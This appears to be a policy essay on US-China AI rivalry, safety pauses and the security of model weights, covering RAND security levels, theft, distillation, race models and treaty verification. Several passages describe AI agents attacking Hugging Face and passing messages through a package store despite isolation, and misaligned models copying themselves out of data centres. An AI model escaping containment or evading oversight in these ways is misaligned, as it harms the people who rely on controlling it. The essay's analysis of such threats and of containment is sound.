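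American policy towards China followed the same pattern. On 16 September Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). In October the government planned to propose an emergency notification system with China (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). By November Bessent was describing a dialogue in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

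The administration accepted audits, tests and emergency contacts within weeks of refusing a pause. These measures take money and attention, but officials can adopt them without expecting to lose any of their lead over rivals. We would expect these choices from officials who judged safety measures by their effect on the lead. But a government that disliked burdening its industry might choose in much the same way, so we can't tell from these choices why officials refused a pause.

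### What surveys and experiments can tell us

An experiment would be the best way to separate the causes. Researchers could brief some officials on Chinese theft of model weights, others on AI agents that escaped their developers, and a third group on neither. They could then ask everyone whether to delay a new model by three months for safety tests. If the officials briefed on theft were less willing to delay than the third group, the framing would be affecting their judgment. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with either officials or ordinary voters.

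The closest American attempt to test this is a 2019 survey experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They were then randomly assigned to read different arguments about it, including a nationalist one. The researchers concluded that anyone who wants to convey the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-offs between policies. Because even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning, the experiment can compare arguments about a race but can't show what people would have thought without hearing of one.

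*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment in which reminders of the competition with the United States over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, made Chinese internet users more willing to give their personal data to private companies. This suggests that rivalry can persuade people to give up a protection when doing so seems to help their own side. However, sharing data with a company is a small personal decision, very different from a government's decision to release a model before the tests are finished.

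Opinion polls give some reason to doubt that the China argument has made the public impatient with safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered American voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told it might give China the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll with a similar result, though the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who want AI regulated, sponsored it.

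Voters in several countries seem to feel the same way. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented sets of rules with randomly varied features, to show which features attract support. Across seven countries, respondents on average favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. The experiment did not test whether reading about an AI race changes these preferences.

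Americans do care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a survey in which people rated the importance of American dominance in AI from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view that there is a competitive race. This is compatible with the other polls, because RAND did not ask people to choose between the lead and safety rules, and a voter who rates the lead 8 out of 10 can still think safety rules matter more.

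These polls make it harder to blame voters for the government's position, since most voters seem willing to lose some of the lead and Bessent and Johnson are not. The polls don't directly measure the views of officials, who receive intelligence reports and spend their time with company leaders and defence planners. If a focus on rivals and spies changes minds, it may change officials' minds before voters'.

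### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

In one well-known case, a government kept racing after its rival had fallen away. The United States began to build an atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would have one first. In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a working bomb. Germany surrendered the following May, but the Americans went on to test a bomb on 16 July 1945 and drop two on Japan in August.

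Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because he thought the reason for his work no longer existed. Hardly any of his colleagues did the same. In a memoir published in 1985, he recalled that some stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

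The case shows that a programme can continue after the fear that created it has gone. The government had spent close to $2 billion and found new uses for the bomb, and stopping would have required someone to make a new decision. Likewise, if American officials became convinced that China was not trying to reach superintelligence first, as present evidence partly suggests, they might well find other reasons to continue at full speed.

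The 1944 case is weaker evidence about safety delays. The choice then was whether to finish the bomb, not whether to finish it more carefully, and the United States was still at war with Japan. The bomb also could not act on its own, so its makers did not face the danger that AI developers worry about.

The Manhattan Project's record on precautions is mixed. Before the Trinity test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found that it could not. On the morning of the test, the team waited about 90 minutes for a storm to pass. Groves did not want to wait for days, partly because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked.

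The later Cold War gives a more encouraging example. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recall the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr developed the first formal methods for analysing the risks of nuclear technology while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. He recommended that nuclear power should never expose a person to an annual risk of death above about 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought engineers should measure the risks and society should decide how much to accept.

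Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use a supposed race with China to escape standards that the United States kept through a real arms race. Starr's figure applied to power stations, which faced less pressure from the Soviet Union than weapons did. Even so, the example counts against the claim that rivalry alone makes strict safety limits politically impossible.

### Is China just an excuse?

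Some critics think officials and companies want speed for commercial reasons and use China as a convenient excuse. On this view, talk about spies does not change what governments do, because they would have protected their companies from regulation anyway.

Companies have used competition with China as an argument against AI regulation. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, written before Trump's second term, reports that Meta had spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a campaign group that ran advertisements describing AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen says that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he mentions China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching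 the word China to something gets it done.

The AI Now Institute found industry groups making the same argument against antitrust enforcement and data privacy laws, neither of which has much to do with whether a model is ready for release. When people use one argument against such different rules, it is reasonable to suspect that they dislike the rules and chose the argument afterwards.

Some of the government's decisions also fit this explanation. On the morning of the day he signed the Accord, Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. His administration has also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to explain if keeping the lead is its top priority. Johnson objected to a slowdown ordered by Congress but not to one chosen by the companies.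 That makes little sense if his only concern is China, because if a slowdown would give China the advantage, it would do so either way.

OpenAI has shown a similar preference for voluntary rules. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, has pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In September OpenAI signed the Accord, which calls for outside audits but does not require them.

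The excuse explanation doesn't fit the events of September 2026 well. By then Amodei was asking for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had expressed similar views, as Qi reported. If officials were only repeating what the companies wanted, their resistance should have weakened, but it didn't. The Chinese telecom expert Ma Jihua would answer that each company wanted only its competitors to slow down. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain why officials turned the request down instead of taking the companies at their word.

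The race also works as an excuse only if somebody believes in it. Andreessen says the policymakers he describes really did change their minds. Transformer accepts that some people who talk about a race are sincere, while others want contracts, looser rules or investment returns. Most plausibly, companies resist regulation for their own reasons, and fear of China makes officials more willing to go along with them.

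Fear of China matters more in some fights over AI safety rules than in others. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Its opponents relied heavily on ordinary arguments about innovation, so commercial resistance can defeat a safety law without much appeal to fear of China. In 2025 the moratorium on state AI laws failed even though its supporters talked about China constantly, so that fear is not always enough to block safety rules.

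The focus on rivals probably mattered most to the people who refused a pause while accepting that AI is dangerous. Trump's remarks about hoaxes suggest that he would have refused anyway. Bessent had named runaway AI as a risk before the Beijing summit in May, and Johnson wanted independent auditors, so both had some reason to consider a delay. Both rejected a pause, saying that America would lose its lead to China, though Johnson also argued that companies could regulate themselves.

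## Why is protecting model weights called a precondition for careful development?

Officials who refuse a pause to preserve America's lead over China assume that American companies can keep that lead. Supporters of strict security doubt this, arguing that if a rival can copy the best American model, racing gains little and slowing down is dangerous. They conclude that companies have to protect their model weights before they can sensibly decide how fast to develop AI.

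### What a stolen copy undoes

Suppose an American company is 12 months ahead of a Chinese rival and pauses for six months to work on alignment. If the rival relies on its own work and moves as fast as the American company did, the American company is still six months ahead when the pause ends. If the rival copies the company's weights on the first day of the pause, it starts level and finishes six months ahead. A company that might lose its weights at any moment can't count on having any time for safety work.

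Theft also undoes safeguards. A company controls a dangerous model partly by filtering out harmful requests and watching for suspicious accounts. Both safeguards run on the company's servers, so a thief who takes the weights leaves them behind. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests. A stolen model keeps that training, but the thief can remove it by training the model a little more. In "Lock Down the Labs", part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner concludes that protective measures are worthless if a terrorist group or hostile government can steal the model and get around them.

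This argument is convincing for misuse but less so for loss of control. A stolen model would keep whatever alignment training its developer had finished, and a government that feared losing control of it would have good reason to leave that training alone. The danger is greater if thieves take a model that its developer has not yet aligned.

A developer's pause doesn't bind someone who has stolen its model. If tests show that a new model is dangerous, the developer can retrain it, keep it private or delete it, but it can't recall a stolen copy, and the thief may never learn what the tests found. Aschenbrenner worries about Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. The first three are much less able to build such models themselves, so this part of the argument would hold even if the United States and China were not competing.

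Aschenbrenner also sees security as the first defence against a misaligned AI. He would build and test AI on computers with no outside connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face illustrate the problem, because OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Controls that stop a spy from sending data out also make it harder for a model to escape, although vetting staff does not.

The precondition argument is strongest for a country that slows down alone. If the United States and China had equally capable AI and both slowed down under a treaty, China would gain little by stealing American weights. Companies would then need to protect their weights mainly from other thieves.

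### Should companies stop until they are secure?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner called for a crash programme to secure model weights because he expected the work to take many years and require new hardware and data centre designs. He warned that if companies started too late, they would reach the edge of superintelligence and have to either press ahead and deliver it to China, or stop until the security was ready and risk losing the lead. He also argued that companies would not act in time on their own, because a company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security loses ground to its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it.

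Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, uses the same premises to argue against racing. American companies say they must push ahead to beat China, but their security is so weak that a state could steal an AI able to do research better than people. Pushing ahead would then strengthen the rival and leave America with no lead to use for alignment work. Harjas therefore thinks America should not let its companies push the frontier until they can withstand state hackers. *The Leopold Model*, an earlier reply to Aschenbrenner, likewise opposes developing frontier models faster, and lists better security among the changes that would have to come first.

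Whether to stop development to secure the weights depends on how likely theft is and how long the security work takes. Suppose the US leads China by 12 months, both progress at the same speed, and a six-month stop would cut the chance of theft to 20%. Stopping leaves a six-month lead with an 80% chance of keeping it, or an expected lead of 4.8 months. Pressing ahead leaves an expected lead of 12 months multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the model. Stopping is therefore better if theft would otherwise be more than 60% likely. If the security work took ten months, theft would have to be more than about 87% likely, and if it took 12 months or more, stopping would never be better by this measure.

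Harjas's conclusion is therefore hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's estimate that the work takes years, unless China moves much more slowly or American companies keep working at a slower pace while they improve security. The calculation also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, but someone who thinks a theft during rapid self-improvement would be catastrophic should stop at a lower chance of theft.

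### RAND's five security levels

Analysts usually describe how well a company protects its weights with a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains the method. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack, sorted attackers by their resources, and estimated which attackers could use each way. A company's level depends on whom it can probably stop:

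| Security level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Capable states carrying out ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

The same government can be the attacker at levels 4 and 5, but it wants the model more at level 5. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency once governments understand it. A company at level 4 could therefore become unsafe even if its defences stayed the same. In 2024 he hoped that American companies could stay ahead of Chinese spies, because China's leaders did not yet fully believe in superintelligence.

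States have already carried out very difficult thefts and break-ins. Aschenbrenner's examples include changes to Google's source code, the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and the infiltration of a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no internet connection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for level 5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Its definition requires only that a company "could plausibly" stop them, since outsiders cannot test a defence against methods they have never seen.

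Aschenbrenner reported a security expert's estimate that if China made stealing the weights of a human-level AI its first priority, it could probably succeed even if private companies made an all-out effort to protect them. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, also calls for a national effort.

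Because the scale ranks attackers by their resources, better AI can lower a company's level. Defences that stopped crime syndicates last year may not stop them this year. Nevo expects AI to make hackers with modest means more dangerous. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* concludes that this has begun, because AI now supplies labour and tools that only well-funded state operations used to have.

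### Where the leading companies stand

In 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own 0-to-4 security scale, and Aschenbrenner thought its security was perhaps the best of any AI company. Companies took the problem more seriously in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it introduced a stricter security standard meant to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state hackers. In August OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security.

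In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said their defences were "well below" what would be needed to stop China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

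The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic agrees on the main point. In its August 2026 risk report, it called state hackers who combine several previously unknown flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards and said no frontier developer could stop them. The blog rud.is (2026) found that AI models' growing hacking ability drove more changes in that report than anything else, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

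The companies have added physical and personnel checks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes tented areas and turnstiles in OpenAI's offices, a building at Meta that most staff can't enter, and people Anthropic recruited from the intelligence services to watch for risks among its own employees. Somebody had hidden a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that foreign governments might pressure employees after they join.

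Several break-ins in 2026 needed nothing like a state's resources:

- In April Anthropic learned that contractors had used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks with its filters for dangerous biology switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acted on a tip from outside, contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the hole the same day.
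- In July the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts with the help of Anthropic's Claude. It reached the company's internal code and submitted a harmless change to prove it, as Harjas recounts.
- In October friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest hack of that period, because OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on Slack.

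These intruders reached models, code and messages, which is not the same as taking a model's weights. A frontier model's weights are a very large file, so a company can limit how much data leaves its data centres and look for unusual transfers. But a state that got as far as Hacktron did would have months to look for a way further in. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. Aschenbrenner adds that the data centres that run models for customers need protection as strict as those that train them, since both hold the weights.

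To improve protection, Rosen wants companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require companies to do more. Such a requirement would solve the problem Aschenbrenner described, because no company would fall behind its American competitors by complying.

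### Stolen weights still need chips

A thief with the weights still needs compute to run them, and much more to train a better model. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not have helped China much without the methods behind it. A stolen model also goes out of date unless the thief can improve it.

The earlier example of a 12-month lead and a six-month pause shows how much difference chips make. Suppose that a shortage of chips slows the rival's progress:

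| Rival's speed compared with the American company's | American company's position after the pause, no theft | After a theft on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| Half | 9 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| One tenth | 11.4 months ahead | 0.6 months behind |

The company loses 12 months to theft in every row. But if the rival works at a tenth of American speed, the company can pause for six months, lose its weights and still be almost level. Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, but that does not mean China would be ten times slower, because better methods and the stolen model itself would help it. Chip controls can still make up for some of the damage from weak security, but they would make up for less as China builds more chips. Aschenbrenner expected that China might eventually build larger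 data centres than the United States.

A shortage of chips matters much less for misuse. A government trying to attack foreign power companies, or a terrorist group seeking help with a biological weapon, might need only a few copies of the model. Weight security is therefore nearly as important for preventing such attacks as it would be if chips were plentiful.

### Secrets that fit into a conversation

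Weight security does not protect the methods that companies use to build their models. A method might be a few lines of code, or the knowledge that a certain approach works. Employees can give away some of these secrets in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such secrets and proposes another five-level scale. RAND considers methods far harder to contain than weights, because a company can keep its weights in a few well-guarded places while its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

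Aschenbrenner gives an example from the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and the result suggested that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard, who had long argued for secrecy, wanted to withhold the number, and the group did not publish it. German physicists got their own measurement wrong, a mistake that Fermi's result might have corrected if published, and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

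Aschenbrenner still thinks companies can keep such secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at each company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He compares them to trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could destroy it by talking to a competitor for an hour. But trading firms don't usually face intelligence agencies. Rivals can also hire the people who know the secrets, and Aschenbrenner imagines a Chinese company offering one of them $100 million.

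Protecting its weights is therefore necessary for a company to keep its lead, but it is not enough, because the company could still lose much of that lead if its methods leaked. A rival would need time and chips to train its own model, so a leaked method usually does damage more slowly than stolen weights. Leaked methods also help fewer thieves, since a terrorist group could use a finished model but could do little with a better way to train one on thousands of chips.

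### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation doesn't require a break-in. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly warned about it and accused six companies based in China of large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic made similar accusations that month, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists Moonshot and DeepSeek among the accused companies.

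Companies try to hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers because it is especially useful for distillation. In October the security firm Xint disclosed a flaw in how OpenAI's systems shorten long conversations. The flaw had let Xint's researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper (Townsend 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

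Guarding the weights of a model already on sale preserves only part of the developer's lead, because rivals can still copy the model through distillation. Distillation usually produces a weaker model than theft would, but it can be enough to keep the copier close behind. The precondition argument is much stronger for unreleased models, because outsiders can't query them. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of an unreleased model that companies would use internally to do AI research. A developer could protect its lead from distillation by keeping its best models private for longer, but it would earn less from them.

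### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights. China has embraced this approach, and researchers say it is narrowing the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, just as a thief could with stolen weights.

Securing a company's model weights protects the public only from abilities that open models don't yet have. Suppose open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If a company finds that its new model could help someone build a weapon, even perfect security can keep that ability from dangerous people for only about four months. After that, they can download something similar. If developing a defence takes a year, the company needs open developers to hold back as well.

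The four months are still worth protecting, since without security a thief might have the model on the first day. Strict security might also lengthen them, because some of the companies that publish their weights learn by copying American models and methods. But securing the weights would not be enough to lengthen them, since a company that let rivals distil its models freely would still be helping them build the next open model.

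## Does better security favour racing or caution?

Strict security changes how much each country gains by hurrying, although its defenders call it neutral because a government with secure models can still choose its speed. A lead that spies can't erase gives the leader time for safety work, but it makes coming second worse, which gives the rival a reason to rush. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what a thief could do with a stolen model.

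### Higher stakes for both sides

If Chinese spies could copy any American model within days, the United States would gain little by building superintelligence first, because China would soon have it too. China would likewise lose little by coming second. If nobody could steal the weights, finishing first would matter more to both countries, so both would have more reason to hurry.

In Roussel and colleagues' model of two equal countries, if better security raised the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 1, losing control would have to be twice as bad (1.6 instead of 0.8) before both countries could keep to a pause.

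In the enmity model, the safest a leader can be without tempting the follower to overtake is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Better American security would raise this limit by increasing the American lead. It would also lower the limit by increasing China's enmity, because China could no longer recover from a defeat by copying the winner.

| Effect of security | Lead | Rival's enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
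|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Only the lead rises | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Both rise by half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Enmity more than doubles | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

In this model, better security has no effect on the safety of the race only if the lead and the rival's enmity rise in the same proportion. If the lead rises by half, for example, security makes the race safer as long as enmity rises by less than half.

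### What a stolen copy is worth to the thief

We can work out which effect is larger by asking what a theft takes away. Suppose the American lead would be 0.5 if nobody stole anything, and China would consider a lasting American victory as bad as a disaster, so its enmity would be 1. Suppose also that a successful theft would remove both the lead and China's fear of losing. If the chance of theft is 60%, the lead averages 0.2 and the enmity 0.4. If security cuts the chance to 40%, they average 0.3 and 0.6. The safety level is 0.5 either way. (The averages are a simplification, since China would know whether its spies had succeeded.)

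The result changes if theft affects one more than the other:

| What a theft removes | Safety at 60% chance of theft | Safety at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All of the lead, half of the fear | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| All of the lead, all of the fear | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half of the lead, all of the fear | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Copying a rival's technology can make a country less afraid of that rival even if it stays behind. With nuclear weapons, for example, a country with a few hundred warheads can deter one with several thousand. Some of today's AI may be similar. China's security minister worries that American models such as Mythos could endanger Chinese infrastructure. A stolen copy could help China find and fix flaws in that infrastructure before America could exploit them, even if America's next model was better.

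A country that stole an AI model that can improve itself, but did nothing with it, would soon be far behind again, so it would still be afraid. It would have to put the copy to work on AI research as fast as it could, and the United States would know this. Security is therefore more likely to favour caution when it protects models that can do AI research than when it protects models whose main danger is hacking.

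### Does easy copying discourage a sprint?

Some people argue that weak security discourages racing, since a developer has less reason to race ahead if it expects its rival to catch up at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides some support for this idea. It models three companies that each decide how much of their compute to spend on research, during the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

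Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan finds that the three companies would slow to the same pace without a rule if each published its research findings immediately. No company could then get ahead of the others, and each company's research would speed up all three, bringing the danger closer in the same proportion as the profits.

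If every company could instantly steal from every other, the effect would be much the same. If theft were slower or less certain, a head start would still count for something, but for less than it does with perfect security. Gan calculates what happens as a head start becomes more valuable:

| A one-year head start multiplies the odds of beating a rival by | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
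|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 55 months | 12% |
| 1.6 | 29 months | 49% |
| 2.5 (the main case) | 18 months | 75% |
| 6 | 15 months | 81% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the value of a head start so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

The mechanism doesn't fit Chinese espionage well, because the companies in the model compete with each other and Chinese spies do not pass what they steal to OpenAI's American competitors. A company that loses its weights to China keeps its lead over American rivals, so it still has nearly as much commercial reason to hurry. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, and notes that private research and delays in sharing would each restore some of the incentive to race.

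The companies' behaviour also counts against the idea that expecting theft strongly deters racing. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at the leading companies had told him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already". If the idea were right, these companies should have been the first to slow down, but they kept racing.

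### Why the timing matters

Security may do the most harm if it comes late. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it at once. The US government then secures the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China already has the tool it needs to build its own, so the United States races to stay ahead. Earlier security would have given the United States a longer lead and a stronger position in any negotiation.

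Theft of a model can leave its developer no time for caution, even if the thief is probably far behind. Suppose an American company could get from its new model to superintelligence in 8 months at full speed. China has a fifth of the compute, so with the stolen model it would most likely need 40 months. But nobody knows how fast such research would go, and a cautious American planner might allow for China needing only 5, which would leave the company no time to spare. If China first had to spend at least 12 months building an equivalent model, the planner could count on 17 months, and the company could work at half speed and still finish first.

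One argument against improving security in advance is that a company with a dangerous model and poor security might have to pause until it fixed the problem, which would give safety researchers time. But a government that feared China might let the company continue. Even if the government ordered a pause, it would come at a poor time, because a pause is more useful once developers have models that can help with safety research. Relying on poor security to cause a pause also means accepting a high chance that someone steals the model first.

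### Security as a brake

Strict security slows research, which might seem to favour caution. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people working to make RAND's security level 5 achievable. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, she said that dividing information as tightly as secret government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and government security clearances take too long for the industry. She also said it was an open question whether a company at level 5 could still run its models for customers.

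*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that security able to stop a superpower is implausible, because it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. It reports that at most of these companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance.

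These costs help explain why companies, according to Rodriguez, are not trying very hard to keep China out. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and massive investment. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one to two years.

Slowing a company down does not necessarily make it safer. Rules that restrict access to a model also hinder the alignment researchers who need to study it, and they slow only the country that adopts them. If the United States leads by 12 months and security slows its research by 10%, it loses 2.4 months of its lead over two years, a small loss compared with the 12 months it would lose to a theft. If security halves its speed, the lead is gone after two years without any theft. A government could justify that much slowing only if it valued the slower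 pace for its own sake or had persuaded China to slow down too.

Many people who work on security are trying to keep it from slowing AI development. Thiergart wants protection that lets the industry keep a competitive pace, and suggested in *Security* that the government could reward secure companies with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Both rewards would help companies build data centres faster, so a company that qualified might develop AI more quickly than if nobody had asked it to improve its security.

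### The model as an insider

Some security measures favour caution whatever China does. Thiergart argues that companies should treat their own AI models as a new type of insider threat, because a misaligned model might try to take control of resources or copy itself out of the data centre. She thinks that no design could contain superintelligence indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

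The Hugging Face attack shows how an ordinary security rule could help. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving access to model weights only to staff who need it. The same principle, applied to AI agents, would have stopped OpenAI's agents from writing to the package store they used as a message board. Separating the agents would have slowed OpenAI's research only slightly.

A company with a fixed security budget has to choose between measures that stop only spies, such as background checks, and measures that also restrain its own AI systems, such as limits on outgoing data. A government worried mainly about China might mistakenly fund the first kind.

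### Proving restraint without giving away secrets

Security can also make it harder for two countries to slow down together, because a country that hides its work can't easily show that it has stopped. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call it the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman argue that countries rarely agree to limit costly weapons because inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they weaken its defences. An inspector checking that an army has given up one weapon may learn which others it has.

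The problem is worse when outsiders can't distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, because inspectors then have to look closely. It is also worse when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, because a close look then reveals a lot. Both are true of AI in general, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty could cover all of it. They are more hopeful about a treaty on projects to build superintelligence, which would need unusually large data centres. Countries could also reduce what inspectors learn by keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run military AI. Verifying such a treaty would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many small sites.

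Protecting model weights interferes less with inspection than protecting research methods does. A company can guard its weights closely and still let inspectors count its chips, but to check for a secret improvement in methods, inspectors might have to read the code that the company is trying to keep from spies.

In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo thought it would be relatively easy to track where chips are and whether they are switched on. Inspectors would need to cover a very large majority of them, so that any hidden data centre would be small by comparison. He thought that telling whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one needs more research, and that doing so without leaking state secrets needs more still. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect code on site and report only whether the project was complying. Both governments would then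 have to trust the AI inspector, which would be difficult while alignment is unsolved.

Until such tools exist, spying partly substitutes for inspection. A country that can see inside a rival's companies knows roughly how far it is ahead or behind. Suppose two countries are level, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If that possibility frightens them enough, both speed up, each sees the other speeding up, and both speed up again. Better security on both sides would make this more likely, because each country would know less about the other's progress.

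*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between two companies whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each can see at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither races forever. If this information is very unreliable, a company that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop too. Both may then keep racing forever, in which case disaster is certain.

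The outcome in the model also depends on trust. If the companies have little confidence in each other's rationality, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of confidence they might either race or stop immediately, and at high levels two rational companies almost never race forever. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes trust and transparency as the two ingredients of a successful slowdown. Security reduces transparency unless the parties have another way to check on each other. The model is about companies, which have courts and shared auditors, so the problem is probably harder for governments.

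One way around the problem would be to let a rival query a model without giving it the weights. China could then test American models itself, but it couldn't be sure that it was testing the best one, or that the developer hadn't deliberately weakened the model. It could also train its own models on the answers, a technique called distillation, so this access would give away some of the lead that security was meant to protect.

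### Security and the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the strictest security for a different reason. They argue that the United States and China already deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI, because each could sabotage the other's project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

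Their paper sets out steps that a government could take, from least to most aggressive:

1. Spying on a project's messages, staff and offices.
2. Secretly damaging it, for instance by making chips fail more often or spoiling the training of a model.
3. Openly attacking data centres or power plants with computer viruses or other hacking tools.
4. Bombing them.
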